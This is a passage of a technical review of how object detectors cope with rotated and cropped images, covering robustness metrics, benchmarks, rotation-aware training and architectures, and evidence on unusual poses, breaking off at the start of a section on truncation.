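Detectors that do well on ordinary pictures usually do better on difficult ones too, so a new detector may score higher on a hard test only because it is better overall. Effective robustness is an attempt to separate robustness from overall accuracy. It is a detector's AP on the hard test minus the AP typical of detectors with the same score on the ordinary test.

In 2023, Mao, Chen and colleagues, in *COCO-O*, applied this idea to object detection. They collected 6,782 pictures from the internet, with 26,624 labelled objects from COCO's 80 classes. The pictures fall into six groups: sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects such as origami, and bad weather. The researchers then fitted a line to the results of 11 classic detectors on COCO and COCO-O. Its slope was 0.45, so they defined

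ER = AP(COCO-O) − 0.45 × AP(COCO)

DETR scores 42.0 on COCO, so the line predicts 18.9 on COCO-O. It scores 17.1, which gives an effective robustness of −1.8. The basic Faster R-CNN scores 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O, which gives an effective robustness of −0.4. DETR is therefore slightly more accurate on the unusual pictures but falls further below its predicted score. Replacing the backbone of Faster R-CNN with a newer transformer raised effective robustness to +4.3, while most changes to other parts of the detector had little effect.

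Effective robustness (ER) can be written in terms of the retained share, r = AP(COCO-O) / AP(COCO), as ER = AP(COCO) × (r − 0.45). A detector that retains 45% of its accuracy scores zero whether its AP is 10 or 60, so effective robustness is a poor measure of absolute accuracy. Mao and colleagues report similar effective robustness for a detector called SSD (−0.18) and for RobustDet (−0.28), a version trained to resist adversarial attacks, but SSD scores 18.7 AP on COCO-O and RobustDet scores 13.7.

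Training data can also inflate effective robustness. The best detectors on COCO-O were trained on very large collections of additional pictures, which Mao and colleagues caution may have included sketches and cartoons. Similarly, a detector trained on rotated pictures would have high effective robustness in a rotation test. This would help users, but it would not show that the network's design handles rotation better.

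The slope of 0.45 applies only to COCO-O. Using it for rotation would give the invented detector an effective robustness of 28.7 − 18, or +10.7. That looks excellent, but it mostly reflects that sketches are harder for detectors than moderate tilts. A tester would first have to measure a group of ordinary detectors at the same angles. If these kept 75% of their AP on average (also an invented figure), the expected score would be 30 and the effective robustness −1.3.

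### Counting the errors

AP combines missed objects, false detections and the order of the confidence scores. To separate them, *ContextShift* counts the false negatives, false positives and predictions per image and reports how much each count changes. For false negatives at severity s, the change in percent is

δ_s = 100 × (FN_s − FN_clean) / FN_clean

and the summary is the average over severities. The invented detector's false negatives rise by 12%, 40% and 80%, or 44% on average. Its false positives fall by 2% on average and its predictions by 19%. A tester can see from this that the detector returns fewer boxes, not more wrong ones. In another detector, the same fall in AP could come from a flood of false positives, which would call for a different remedy.

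The total number of predictions is the sum of correct predictions and false positives, so it falls by the number of objects lost plus any reduction in false positives.

These counts require a confidence threshold, which *ContextShift* sets at 0.25. They can therefore show a loss that does not appear in AP. If rotation halved every confidence score in the test set and changed nothing else, AP would stay the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. But every object that scored between 0.25 and 0.5 when upright would now count as missed.

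Percentage increases in errors can also mislead, because they depend on how many errors the detector made to begin with. If one detector goes from missing one object per image to missing two, its errors increase by 100%. If another goes from three to four, its errors increase by 33%. The first detector looks worse, although both miss one more object per image than before and the first still misses fewer in total.

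This affects one comparison in *ContextShift*. The detectors it tested had nearly equal relative drops on COCO-O, between 49.6% and 50.8%, but their false negatives rose by between 23.5% and 71.8% under ContextShift's changes. *ContextShift* concludes that its benchmark makes the detectors easier to tell apart. But some of the difference may come from the detectors' different starting points, and the two sets of figures come from different images.

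The result also depends on which objects the tester counts. Say a tester rotates only one of seven objects in each picture, and the invented detector's chance of missing it rises from 36% to 64%. False negatives then increase by about 80% among the rotated objects, but by only 11% among all objects. *ContextShift* recommends reporting both figures, the first to measure the effect of the change and the second to estimate its effect on the whole scene.

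### How often each angle occurs

A second invented detector, B, is less accurate on upright pictures but loses little accuracy when they are rotated. It scores 30, 29, 28 and 27 at the four angles. The table compares it with the first detector, now called A.

| Number | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright AP | 40 | 30 | A |
| Mean AP after rotation | 28.7 | 28.0 | A |
| Mean absolute drop | 11.3 | 2.0 | B |
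| Mean share retained | 72% | 93% | B |
| rAUC, 15° to 45° | 0.725 | 0.933 | B |
| STD_AP | 7.5 | 1.1 | B |
| Lowest AP | 20 | 27 | B |
| Effective robustness, slope 0.75 | −1.3 | +5.5 | B |

Detector B does better on six of the eight numbers, although A is more accurate at three of the four angles. The better choice depends on where the camera will be and how often it tilts.

The obvious solution is to weight each angle by its frequency in use, p(θ), and to report Σ p(θ) × AP(θ). Suppose a camera on a pole is upright in 90% of its pictures and tilted by 15, 30 and 45 degrees in 7%, 2% and 1%. Detector A then has a weighted AP of 36 + 2.52 + 0.6 + 0.2, or 39.3, and B has 29.9. On a drone that takes equally many pictures at all four angles, A would have 31.5 and B 28.5. (These are averages of separate AP values. If the tester pools all the pictures and computes a single AP, the result is somewhat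 different, because the evaluator then ranks all the predictions together.)

For the camera on the pole, the weighted AP can hide a complete failure at 45 degrees. If detector A found nothing at that angle, the figure would fall only from 39.3 to 39.1. This drop of 0.2 points would be easy to miss in a table of results, as it is smaller than the 0.9 points by which Robinson and colleagues' measurement of YOLOv8 differed from the published one. Yet if 100,000 pedestrians pass the camera in a year and are spread evenly over its pictures, the detector would miss all 1,000 who appear at 45 degrees.

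Missing a person is no less dangerous at a rare angle, which may coincide with an emergency, for example when a collision has knocked the camera out of position. An average weighted by how often each angle occurs helps estimate how many errors to expect in a year, but the tester also needs the AP at each angle, or a metric that weights errors by their danger instead of their frequency.

Rare angles also need enough pictures. If 5,000 test pictures follow the frequencies above, only 50 are tilted by 45 degrees, too few for a reliable AP over 80 classes. The tester can solve this by rotating all 5,000 pictures by 45 degrees and applying the weights afterwards.

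### Scoring a detector against itself

All the numbers so far require labelled pictures, which the operator of a new camera may not have. Relative mAP doesn't require labels. The tester runs the detector on the original picture, treats its detections as the correct answers, and scores the detections on the changed picture against them. Relative mAP is different from the relative drop, which compares two scores that both use human labels.

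Suppose a picture shows ten pedestrians and the detector finds six of them. After a rotation, it finds five of those six. Recall falls from 60% to 50% when measured against human labels, and from 100% to 83% when measured against the detector's own answers on the original picture. The four pedestrians that the detector missed in the original don't lower the second recall figure. If it finds one of them after the rotation, the second method counts that correct detection as a false positive. If it takes a mannequin for a person in both pictures, the second method counts the mistake as correct.

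Relative mAP treats a detector's original detections as the correct answers, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy. It is reasonable for finding which angles affect a detector's output, but it is a poor basis for choosing between detectors, because one that finds only the easiest objects can score very well. The score also depends on the confidence threshold for the original detections, since a low threshold lets in many doubtful boxes that may disappear after the slightest change to the image.

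Rotation adds another difficulty because the reference boxes have to turn with the image. A detector that returns only upright boxes doesn't provide the object outlines needed to compute the new boxes.

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), a free software package for testing image models, has changed how it describes mAP scores that use the detector's own detections on the original picture as the correct answers. NRTK's *Demonstrating Affine Transformations*, a worked example with shifts, rotations and crops, called these scores "relative" mAP in its version 0.25 edition. It distinguished them from "traditional" mAP, which is scored against human labels and which it described as a measure of "absolute" performance. The version 0.27 edition drops this explanation and the word "relative", and its opening guidance refers to "absolute mAP scores". The code still scores against the detector's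 own detections, so "absolute" now refers to what the earlier edition called "relative" mAP.

The later edition, 0.27, corrects one mistake. The earlier edition's charts had negative AP spikes, which it attributed to low-confidence false detections, but AP cannot be negative. The 0.27 edition explains that the metric software returns −1 when it has nothing to compute, and it replaces these values with zero.

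The results in both editions need caution because they come from a single street picture from VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs. A small YOLO11 model detected 15 cars, five people, two trucks and one motorcycle in it. Because mAP averages over classes, the motorcycle counts as much as all the cars together, and missing it alone lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.75.

AP50 fell to zero once the maximum shift reached about 20 pixels in a picture of 960 by 540. NRTK suggests that the black area left by the shift may be responsible, but a shift of 20 pixels across and 20 down leaves less than 6% of the picture black. A likelier explanation is that the reference boxes stayed in place while the picture moved, though neither edition says whether they did. All the detections were smaller in area than 96 by 96 pixels. Even a box of that size, moved 20 pixels across and 20 down, has an IoU of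 only 0.46 with its old position. AP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, so even a perfect detector would score zero if the reference boxes stayed in place.

The example checks that the unchanged picture scores 1.0 against itself, but it would score 1.0 whether or not the test moves the boxes. A better check shifts the picture and the original detections by the same amount, then submits the shifted detections as if the detector had produced them. If the score is below 1.0 and no box has crossed the edge of the picture, the error is in the test.

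### What the main benchmarks leave out

The leading robustness benchmarks for object detectors rarely include rotation or cropping.

| Benchmark | Image changes | Main numbers | Rotation | Cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-C (2019) | 15 corruptions | mPC, rPC | no | no |
| COCO-O (2023), by Mao and colleagues | art styles, handmade objects, bad weather | AP, effective robustness | no | no |
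| DetecBench (2025), in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* | corruptions, adversarial attacks | lowest AP | no | no |
| COCO-Degradation (2026), by Becker and colleagues | 59 kinds of degradation | relative AP drop | no | no |
| *Robust Onion* (2026), by Pathak and colleagues | mainly turbulence, motion blur, pixelation | share retained | no | no |
| *ContextShift* (2026) | rotated, moved and resized objects, new backgrounds | rAUC, changes in error counts | single objects | no |

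DetecBench is the largest of these by number of runs, with 61 detectors and 4,087 evaluations. Its description mentions 25 corruptions but names only 23, of which 15 come from COCO-C and eight from the newer 3D Common Corruptions. Some of these eight use the depth of the scene, such as fog that thickens with distance. Several of the 23 imitate the blur of a moving camera, and the elastic transform displaces parts of the picture, but none rotates or crops it. For attacks, DetecBench reports the lowest AP under two standard methods. In its results, a detector's accuracy on clean pictures was only weakly linked to its resistance to attacks.

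COCO-O contains some unusual poses, distorted shapes and partly hidden objects because its pictures come from the internet. But Mao and colleagues did not label these difficulties separately, so a low score cannot be traced to any of them.

The omission is most visible in COCO-Degradation. Becker and colleagues sort image problems into 12 groups, and they list rotation, shifts, changes of size and tilt under geometric distortions. But of the 59 degradations they tested, only the elastic transform and jitter belong to that group. The elastic transform moves parts of the picture without moving the labels, and the researchers warn that some of the measured loss comes from this mismatch.

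A practical reason for leaving rotation and cropping out of a benchmark is that they require new labels, while images with added noise or fog can keep COCO's labels.

*ContextShift* rotates single objects inside 1,582 pictures. To keep the test clean, it excludes any object that would touch another labelled object or cross the edge of the picture at any tested angle, and any object whose bounding box covers at least a quarter of the picture. Its rotation results therefore leave out large objects, crowded scenes and objects cut off by the frame.

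Researchers have had to build their own tests of how detectors respond to a tilted camera or a truncated pedestrian, as Kalra and colleagues and Shibata and colleagues did for rotation. Because these tests differ in their angles, labels and metrics, ten-point drops reported in two papers may not be comparable.

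## How much accuracy does rotation cost, and can training restore it?

A detector trained on upright photographs lost a quarter of its AP when tested on COCO images rotated by about 30 degrees. Four detectors lost more than half of their AP on upside-down images. Training on rotated images recovers part of the loss if the bounding boxes are accurate, and some other remedies recover more but need extra computation. Most of these measurements date from 2020 to 2022, and searches in December 2026 found no repeats on today's leading detectors.

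### Tilts of up to 40 degrees

Kalra and colleagues measured the effect of moderate tilts by training the one-stage detector RetinaNet on COCO and testing it on rotated validation images, grouped by angle in steps of 10 degrees. They computed the correct boxes from object outlines, so label errors cannot explain the results.

After training on upright pictures only, RetinaNet scored 39.3 AP in the 0-degree group, 37.5 in the 10-degree group, 33.7 in the 20-degree group and 29.2 in the 30-degree group. The drop grew with each step. A camera tilted by a few degrees therefore loses little accuracy, but in the 30-degree group the detector kept only 74% of its upright AP. AP50 fell by nearly the same proportion, from 59.7 to 45.4, so a more lenient overlap requirement does not remove the problem. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, gave similar results.

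### Upside-down pictures and arbitrary angles

Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, flipped COCO's validation images top to bottom, which is the same as rotating them 180° and then mirroring them left to right. Detectors normally see mirrored images in training, so most of the difficulty should come from the rotation. The flip also avoids the empty corners, blurring and uncertain bounding boxes that other rotations cause.

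| Detector | Upright AP | Flipped AP | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 15.5 | 43% |
| RetinaNet | 40.0 | 18.7 | 47% |
| FCOS | 42.8 | 19.1 | 45% |

Accuracy fell most on small objects. Faster R-CNN's AP dropped from 21.5 to 6.2 on objects under 32 by 32 pixels, a loss of 71%, compared with 47% on large objects. A likely reason is that a detector needs the surroundings, which are also upside down, to recognise an object a few pixels wide.

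The loss varies greatly between classes, which the averages don't show. When objects were flipped, the AP of FCOS, a one-stage detector, fell from 58.1 to 51.1 on frisbees and from 55.4 to 43.8 on pizzas, but from 43.0 to 3.5 on cars and from 32.1 to 3.4 on chairs. The upright scores are for objects with the background removed, which barely changed the detector's overall AP. Flipping a pizza hardly changes how it looks, but flipping a car puts its wheels where the roof should be.

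COCO-Rot, a version of COCO that Shibata and colleagues rotated to arbitrary angles, is a similarly hard test. If the angles are spread evenly around the circle, three quarters of the pictures are more than 45 degrees from upright. Faster R-CNN trained on upright pictures scored 15.8 AP on it, while the basic Faster R-CNN scores about 37 on ordinary COCO.

### Why a turned picture confuses the network

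One cause of the accuracy loss is photographer's bias, which leaves few tilted or upside-down objects in the training data. Training on pictures at all angles would remove this cause, but the network would still have to learn each orientation more or less separately, because its layers respond differently to a pattern when it is rotated.

For a convolutional layer, let f be the picture, ψ one of the filters, ∗ the operation of sliding it across the picture and R a rotation. Then

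(Rf) ∗ ψ = R(f ∗ R⁻¹ψ)

Filtering the turned picture gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter turned the other way, then turning the output. Equivariance requires the result to be R(f ∗ ψ), where the original is filtered with the unchanged filter and the output is then turned. The two results are equal for every picture only if the filter looks the same after the turn, as a round blob does. A filter that responds to horizontal edges, such as the line of a car's roof, responds weakly when that line becomes vertical. Another filter may respond instead, but the later layers were trained to use the first one's response.

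Transformers have the same weakness for a different reason. They first convert each patch of pixels into a list of numbers, using a fixed weight for each pixel position, so a rotated patch produces different numbers. Most transformers also add information about where each patch lies, which rotation changes too. Attention, the operation that combines information from different patches, does not itself depend on their order.

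A further, smaller cause is downsampling, in which a layer keeps only every second position to make the grid coarser. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*, explain how this breaks the symmetry. Suppose a layer downsamples a row of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, by keeping cells 1 and 3. After a half turn the row reads 4, 3, 2, 1, and the layer keeps cells 4 and 2, which cover different parts of the picture. With five cells, it keeps cells 1, 3 and 5 before the turn and the same cells in reverse order after it. Detectors usually work with even sizes, because they halve the grid several times.

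Shibata and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the backbone. They rotated an image, passed it through the backbone, rotated the features back to upright and gave them to the usual detection head. This put the objects back in their original places, so the original boxes applied. AP still fell steeply as the angle grew, both with ResNet-50, a convolutional backbone, and with Swin-T, a transformer. Rotation therefore changes the features enough to cause errors in the head, even when the boxes stay the same.

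### Training on rotated pictures

Kalra and colleagues also trained RetinaNet on rotated images. They sampled the angles from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, so about half the training images were rotated by more than 10 degrees and about one in twenty by more than 30. The results depended heavily on how they drew the training boxes.

| Training | AP, 0° | AP, 10° | AP, 20° | AP, 30° |
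|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright pictures only | 39.3 | 37.5 | 33.7 | 29.2 |
| Rotated, largest-box labels | 35.2 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| Rotated, ellipse labels | 38.2 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 30.0 |
| Rotated, ellipse labels with uncertainty-aware loss | 39.3 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 32.7 |
| Rotated, outline labels | 39.7 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 34.1 |

Training on rotated pictures with largest-box labels, which enclose the whole rotated box, taught the detector to draw oversized boxes. In the 30-degree group, its AP75 was only 10.9, compared with 30.4 for the detector trained without rotated pictures. It could still find the objects, with an AP50 of 46.3, slightly above the other detector's 45.4. Even boxes picked at random from those that could be correct worked better as labels, with 28.3 AP in the same group.

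Ellipse labels, which treat the object as an ellipse that fills its original box, removed most of the harm but brought little benefit. AP was 0.8 points higher than with upright training in the 30-degree group and slightly lower in the other three. Nearly all the gain in the fourth row of the table comes from the change to the loss.

The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. One part of it depends on the class name and another, the regression loss, on how far the predicted box is from the label. Kalra and colleagues switch the second part off when the label is doubtful and the prediction is already close. "Close" means that the IoU of the predicted box and the label exceeds a threshold that depends on the angle θ. The threshold is 0.5 or C(θ), whichever is larger, where

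C(θ) = 1 − (1 − cos 4θ) / (2 − 2 cos 4δ)

The setting δ is the angle at which C reaches 0.5. For COCO the best value they tried was 10 degrees. An upright picture then has a threshold of 1, so the detector always pays for an inaccurate box. At 5 degrees the threshold is 0.87. From 10 to 80 degrees it stays at 0.5, and at a quarter turn, where the label is exact again, it returns to 1. (At one point the paper words the rule the other way round, but that version would switch off the box penalty for upright pictures, whose labels are the most reliable.)

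Suppose a bus seen from the side fills the box in the earlier example, which is 100 by 40 and turned by 30 degrees. If the detector predicts the correct new box, its IoU with the ellipse label is 0.60. The ordinary loss would push the detector towards the smaller, wrong box. The new loss does not change the prediction because 0.60 is above 0.5, so the detector can keep the tight boxes it learned to draw on nearly upright pictures.

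Together, the ellipse and the new loss scored 51.6 on AP50 in the 30-degree group, compared with 51.8 for outline labels. On AP75 they were two points behind. The result matters because most data sets have no outlines.

But even outline labels restored only about half of the accuracy lost at a 30-degree tilt, 4.9 of 10.1 points. One reason may be that few training pictures were strongly tilted. The experiment used only one distribution of angles, so it does not show how much a wider one would recover. Part of the remaining gap may also come from the artificial corners and resampled pixels in the rotated test pictures.

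The choice of labels also affects accuracy on upright images. On photographs of transparent objects in bins, training with largest-box labels reduced upright AP from 48.5 to 37.5, while the ellipse with the new loss raised it to 50.4. On three other data sets, the largest box again lowered AP and the ellipse with the new loss again raised it, each by less than two points.

### Combining several turned copies

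Test-time augmentation can improve accuracy on rotated pictures without retraining. The detector runs on several rotated copies of a picture, and software rotates the resulting boxes back and merges them. With four copies a quarter turn apart, one is always within 45 degrees of upright. On COCO-Rot, this raised Faster R-CNN from 15.8 to 24.7 AP. Shibata and colleagues got almost the same score, 24.6, by training the detector's head on rotated pictures instead, and combining the two methods gave 27.6.

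More copies should help, since one of them would be closer to upright. But with 8 or 16 copies the benefit disappeared, because at angles other than quarter turns the boxes become too loose when the software turns them back. Shibata and colleagues therefore combine the copies earlier, while they are still features and no boxes exist. Their method, augmented feature pooling, works as follows:

1. The program makes 16 copies of the picture, each turned 22.5 degrees further than the last.
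2. The backbone converts each copy into grids of features.
3. The program turns each grid back, so that a given cell refers to the same part of the original picture in all 16.
4. For every cell and every feature, it keeps the highest of the 16 values.
5. The head receives this combined grid and predicts boxes once, as usual.

For a picture x, a backbone F and a set of angles Θ, the value of element k in the combined grid is

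x̂_k = max over θ in Θ of (R₋θ F(R_θ x))_k

If the feature for "wheel" is 0.2 in the copy where a car lies on its side and 0.9 in the copy where it stands upright, the head receives 0.9. Turning the original picture by 22.5 degrees produces the same 16 copies in a different order, apart from effects at the corners and from resampling. The maximum does not depend on the order, so the combined grid turns with the picture. The features are therefore equivariant to 16 rotations, although the backbone itself is not equivariant to any of them. The head still receives a turned grid and has to learn from examples which upright box to draw.

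Pooling raised Faster R-CNN's AP on COCO-Rot to 30.0. It also helped five other detectors, including the one-stage models FSAF, ATSS and YOLOF. In all the results below, the head was trained on rotated images.

| Detector | AP, no further remedy | AP, four copies, boxes merged | AP, 16 copies, features pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 24.6 | 27.6 | 30.0 |
| RetinaNet | 24.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 |
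| FSAF | 24.6 | 27.3 | 30.1 |
| ATSS | 26.6 | 29.3 | 32.2 |
| YOLOF | 24.4 | 26.9 | 28.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 35.9 | 37.6 | 39.5 |

Deformable DETR scored higher without pooling than any of the other detectors did with it, so in 2022 the choice of detector mattered more than whether it used pooling.

The main drawback is running time. The backbone usually accounts for most of a detector's computation, and here it has to run 16 times per picture. If each run takes 8 milliseconds and the head takes 2, the total rises from 10 to 130 milliseconds, unless the hardware can process the copies in parallel. Shibata and colleagues give no running times, but they show that fewer angles can be enough if the camera tilts only moderately. Five copies within 45 degrees of upright improved accuracy over a wide range around the upright position, and would take 42 milliseconds in the same example.

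In the COCO-Rot experiments, they froze the backbones, which had learned from upright pictures, and trained only the heads. This makes training quick, but it limits the comparison. Ordinary training that also updated the backbone on rotated pictures would probably score higher than 24.6 AP, and the advantage of pooling might then be smaller than 5.4 points.

### Networks and boxes designed for rotation

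Aerial photographs have no natural "up", so researchers who work with them have tried to build rotation into the network. A rotation-equivariant network learns each filter once and applies it in several orientations. With eight orientations, each filter produces eight feature grids. When the picture turns by one step (45 degrees), each grid turns with it and moves into the next grid's place. The network therefore does not need to learn separately what a ship looks like pointing north and pointing east.

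*ReDet* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2021) was the first to use such a network for aerial detection, but its ordinary downsampling made it only approximately equivariant. Wu and colleagues corrected this in their detector, MessDet, by adding a layer that trims each even-sized grid by one cell before downsampling. They then compared strictly and approximately equivariant versions on the DOTA aerial photographs, using the standard DOTA score, which requires an IoU of 0.5.

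| Detector | Rotation built in | Parameters (millions) | AP50 on DOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oriented R-CNN | no | 41.1 | 75.9 |
| ReDet | approximately | 31.6 | 76.3 |
| RTMDet | no | 52.3 | 78.9 |
| MessDet, approximate | approximately | 15.3 | 78.5 |
| MessDet, strict | strictly | 18.1 | 79.1 |

The gain in accuracy is small. Strict MessDet is 0.3 points ahead of RTMDet, the ordinary detector it is based on, while RTMDet is 2.6 points ahead of the older ReDet. On two other aerial data sets, strict MessDet led RTMDet by 1.3 points. The reduction in size is much larger, with MessDet needing about a third of RTMDet's parameters. MessDet still has to apply every filter in all eight orientations, so it isn't necessarily three times as fast.

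These scores come from ordinary DOTA images, which already show objects pointing in every direction. Wu and colleagues also rotated whole validation images. RTMDet lost accuracy even at quarter turns, where no pixels need resampling, and MessDet lost less. So a detector trained on ships and cars at all angles can still be sensitive to rotation.

It is less certain that the approach would help with street photographs, because a network that treats all directions alike cannot use the fact that cars normally appear upright. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which approximately equivariant classifiers became less equivariant in some layers during training. On aerial pictures, however, they found that the network became more equivariant as it learned. These results suggest that strict equivariance suits pictures without an "up", and that networks trained on ordinary photographs use orientation.

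Oriented boxes solve a different part of the problem, the uncertain label, but the detector must also predict the box's angle, which creates a new difficulty. A rectangle looks the same after a half turn, so its angle needs a range of only 180 degrees, and the two ends of that range describe the same box. If the label is near one end and the prediction is near the other, the predicted box may be almost perfect even though the two angles differ by nearly 180 degrees.

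Jocher and colleagues reduced this problem in the small version of YOLO26. Letting the angle run from −45 to 135 degrees raised AP on DOTA's validation pictures from 47.7 to 49.0. The jump between the two ends then falls on diagonal boxes, which may be why it does less damage. A separate penalty for wrong angles raised AP further, to 50.2. (These figures average over IoU thresholds, so they are not comparable with those in the table.)

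Recent transformer detectors can learn oriented boxes too. *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) adapts the small version of D-FINE, a DETR-type detector, and raises its AP50 on DOTA from 72.4 to 76.1 in three steps. The first trains the network to repair deliberately disturbed boxes, the second refines the angle as a distribution over 32 values, and the third changes how training matches predictions with labels. These steps don't change the number of parameters or the speed. Similar changes raised the AP50 of RT-DETR, a related detector, from 73.9 to 77.3.

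Oriented boxes help a detector describe a tilted object once the detector has recognised it, but they do not make the features of a tilted pedestrian more like those of an upright one. COCO has no oriented boxes, so we cannot assume these results hold for everyday photographs.

### Turning the picture upright first

If a detector works best on upright pictures, another program can straighten the picture first. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) does this by training a small equivariant network to choose among the four quarter turns, leaving the large model unchanged. Its experiments used Mask R-CNN and SAM, a model that outlines objects. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) makes the straightening step twice as fast and reports that both versions preserve the large models' AP.

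A method that only chooses among quarter turns cannot correct a tilt of 30 degrees. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) describes a more flexible method, which searches for the version of a picture that a large pretrained model scores as most typical. It can also handle changes of viewpoint and lighting. Because it tries many versions of every picture, it is probably too slow for a moving car.

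Estimating the angle directly may be quicker. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) describes networks that do this on COCO pictures with an average error of 3.8 degrees. RetinaNet lost only 1.7 points in the 10-degree group, so a leftover tilt of 4 degrees should reduce accuracy very little. However, an average can hide occasional large errors, and if the program mistakes an upright street for an upside-down one, it will turn the picture upside down. The paper's experiments measure the error in the angle, but not a detector's accuracy on the straightened pictures.

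Straightening the image also does nothing for an object that is tilted within a level scene. If a pedestrian has fallen on a crossing, the image is already level, so straightening it leaves the person horizontal.

### Objects turned in depth

A fallen pedestrian or an overturned bus also exposes normally hidden surfaces to the camera. The main evidence on such rotation in depth comes from image classifiers, which name a single object and draw no box. It therefore shows whether networks recognise unusual views, but not how accurately they draw boxes.

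*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested the classifier Inception-v3 on pictures of three-dimensional models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, placed in random positions and orientations on a plain background. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of the pictures, though it was far more accurate on ball-like objects. Rotating an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could cause an error. The 3.09% figure exaggerates the problem for ordinary use, because many of the pictures showed the object small and far away, and because the random orientations included some that are rare in real life, such as upside-down buses.

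The study's only result about a detector is that YOLOv3, trained on COCO, also failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. The researchers selected these poses because Inception-v3 failed on them, so the figure is not YOLOv3's failure rate across all poses. It does suggest that detectors and classifiers have trouble with the same views.

Abbas and Deny ran a more moderate test in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2023). They chose 17 objects that a standard network recognised easily when upright, then turned them around one axis at a time while keeping their size fixed. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5% across 38 classifiers. The best one, a version of Noisy Student trained on 300 million pictures, lost 14.5%. For most networks, rotation in depth was only slightly worse than rotation in the image plane, and a 90-degree turn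 in depth was the hardest.

Noisy Student handled rotation of the whole picture especially well, probably because its training had included rotated pictures. It remained weaker on objects turned in depth. This limits what training can fix, because software cannot simply turn the objects in a stored photograph in depth. Three-dimensional models could supply the missing views, but when Alcorn and colleagues added the misclassified poses of their 30 objects to the training pictures, the classifier did not become much better at recognising other objects of the same classes.

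Combining changes lowers accuracy further. Abbas and Deny found that when they rotated an object around all three axes and changed its size, accuracy fell by between 24.5% and 78.2%. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy after rotation alone by the accuracy after resizing alone predicted the result well. A network that is right 80% of the time after a rotation and 70% after a change of size would be right about 56% of the time after both.

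The loss was smaller on real photographs. Classifiers were on average 5.2% less accurate on footage that people filmed while walking around everyday objects than on typical pictures of the same classes. Abbas and Deny suggest that people filming an object do not capture all of its unusual views.

People recognise objects in unusual poses much better than most networks do, but *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and Perin, 2024) found that people dropped to the networks' level when they saw each picture only briefly. Of the large vision-language models tested, which answer questions about pictures in words, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 were unreliable on unusual poses, while Gemini 1.5 was very robust.

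### What is known about current models

Searches in December 2026 found no test of YOLO26, RF-DETR or D-FINE on images rotated as a whole. The closest evidence is from *ContextShift*, which rotated single objects inside a scene. On those objects, the three models had a relative area under the severity curve of 0.56 to 0.62, compared with 0.51 for Faster R-CNN, so the newer detectors are somewhat more robust to this change but still lose a lot of accuracy.

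Training practice has probably not removed the problem. *CAppleNet* (2026), a study of a detector for the stem and base of apples, reports that the Ultralytics software for training YOLO models does not rotate training pictures by default. Turning on rotations of up to 15 degrees lowered AP slightly on the study's test pictures, from 62.7 to 62.3, though this difference comes from one training run and may be chance. Still, it shows why a developer who tests only on ordinary pictures has little reason to turn rotation on.

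When training includes rotation, recent YOLO models can cope well, at least in simple scenes. Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026), in *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, trained five generations, from YOLOv5 to YOLO11, to find 23 kinds of workshop tools under an overhead camera. The training images included rotations of 15 to 147 degrees, and the test images were rotated by up to 345 degrees. Rotation was among the distortions the detectors handled best, and they handled it much better than strong changes in brightness. Tools on a plain workbench have no usual upright position and little clutter around them, so the result may not hold for street scenes. The researchers left rotation out of their COCO tests, saying that it is not typical of those images and could distort the results by lowering image quality.

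No whole-picture rotation test was found for open-vocabulary detectors either. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) shows that they do badly on aerial photographs. The best of them, OWLv2, found only 24.7% of the objects, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 27.6%. Besides varying in orientation, objects in aerial photographs are often tiny and seen from above, so these scores are little evidence of how rotation itself affects accuracy.

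Researchers have tested vision-language models on rotation more often, but mostly by asking about the rotation rather than asking for bounding boxes. *RotBench* (2025) asks models whether a photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and describes even this four-way choice as a challenge for that year's leading models. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source models averaged 84.2% accuracy when judging whether an object had rotated, but only 37.1% when judging whether the turn was more or less than 90 degrees. Guessing would give 33.3% on the second task, and people scored 93.3%. Proprietary models did better overall but showed the same pattern.

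*Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) introduces a vision-language model for a task closer to detection, estimating which way an object in a scene is facing. Rotating the input by 90 or 270 degrees raised the model's errors to roughly 84 degrees. A 180-degree rotation raised them less, because the scene's vertical axis stayed vertical. The researchers conclude that the model relies on scenes being upright, and they suggest training on rotated images or telling the model which way is down.

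## What happens when part of an object is cut off?

When a crop cuts through a pedestrian, it removes part of the body, removes some of the surroundings, and leaves the rest of the person at the edge of the frame. A test that only crops photographs measures the combined effect of these three changes, but several experiments come close to isolating one of them. Missing parts appear to hurt detection the most. Missing surroundings and a position near the edge mainly affect small objects. Most of the evidence comes from older detectors.

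### How accuracy falls with the visible share

The usual measure of truncation starts from the box around the whole object, including any part outside the frame:

truncation = 1 − (area of the full box inside the frame) / (area of the full box)

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) uses this formula to calculate truncation values in the style of the KITTI driving benchmark. If a pedestrian's box is 200 pixels tall and only the top 80 remain, the truncation is 0.6, because 120 of the 200 pixels are cut off.

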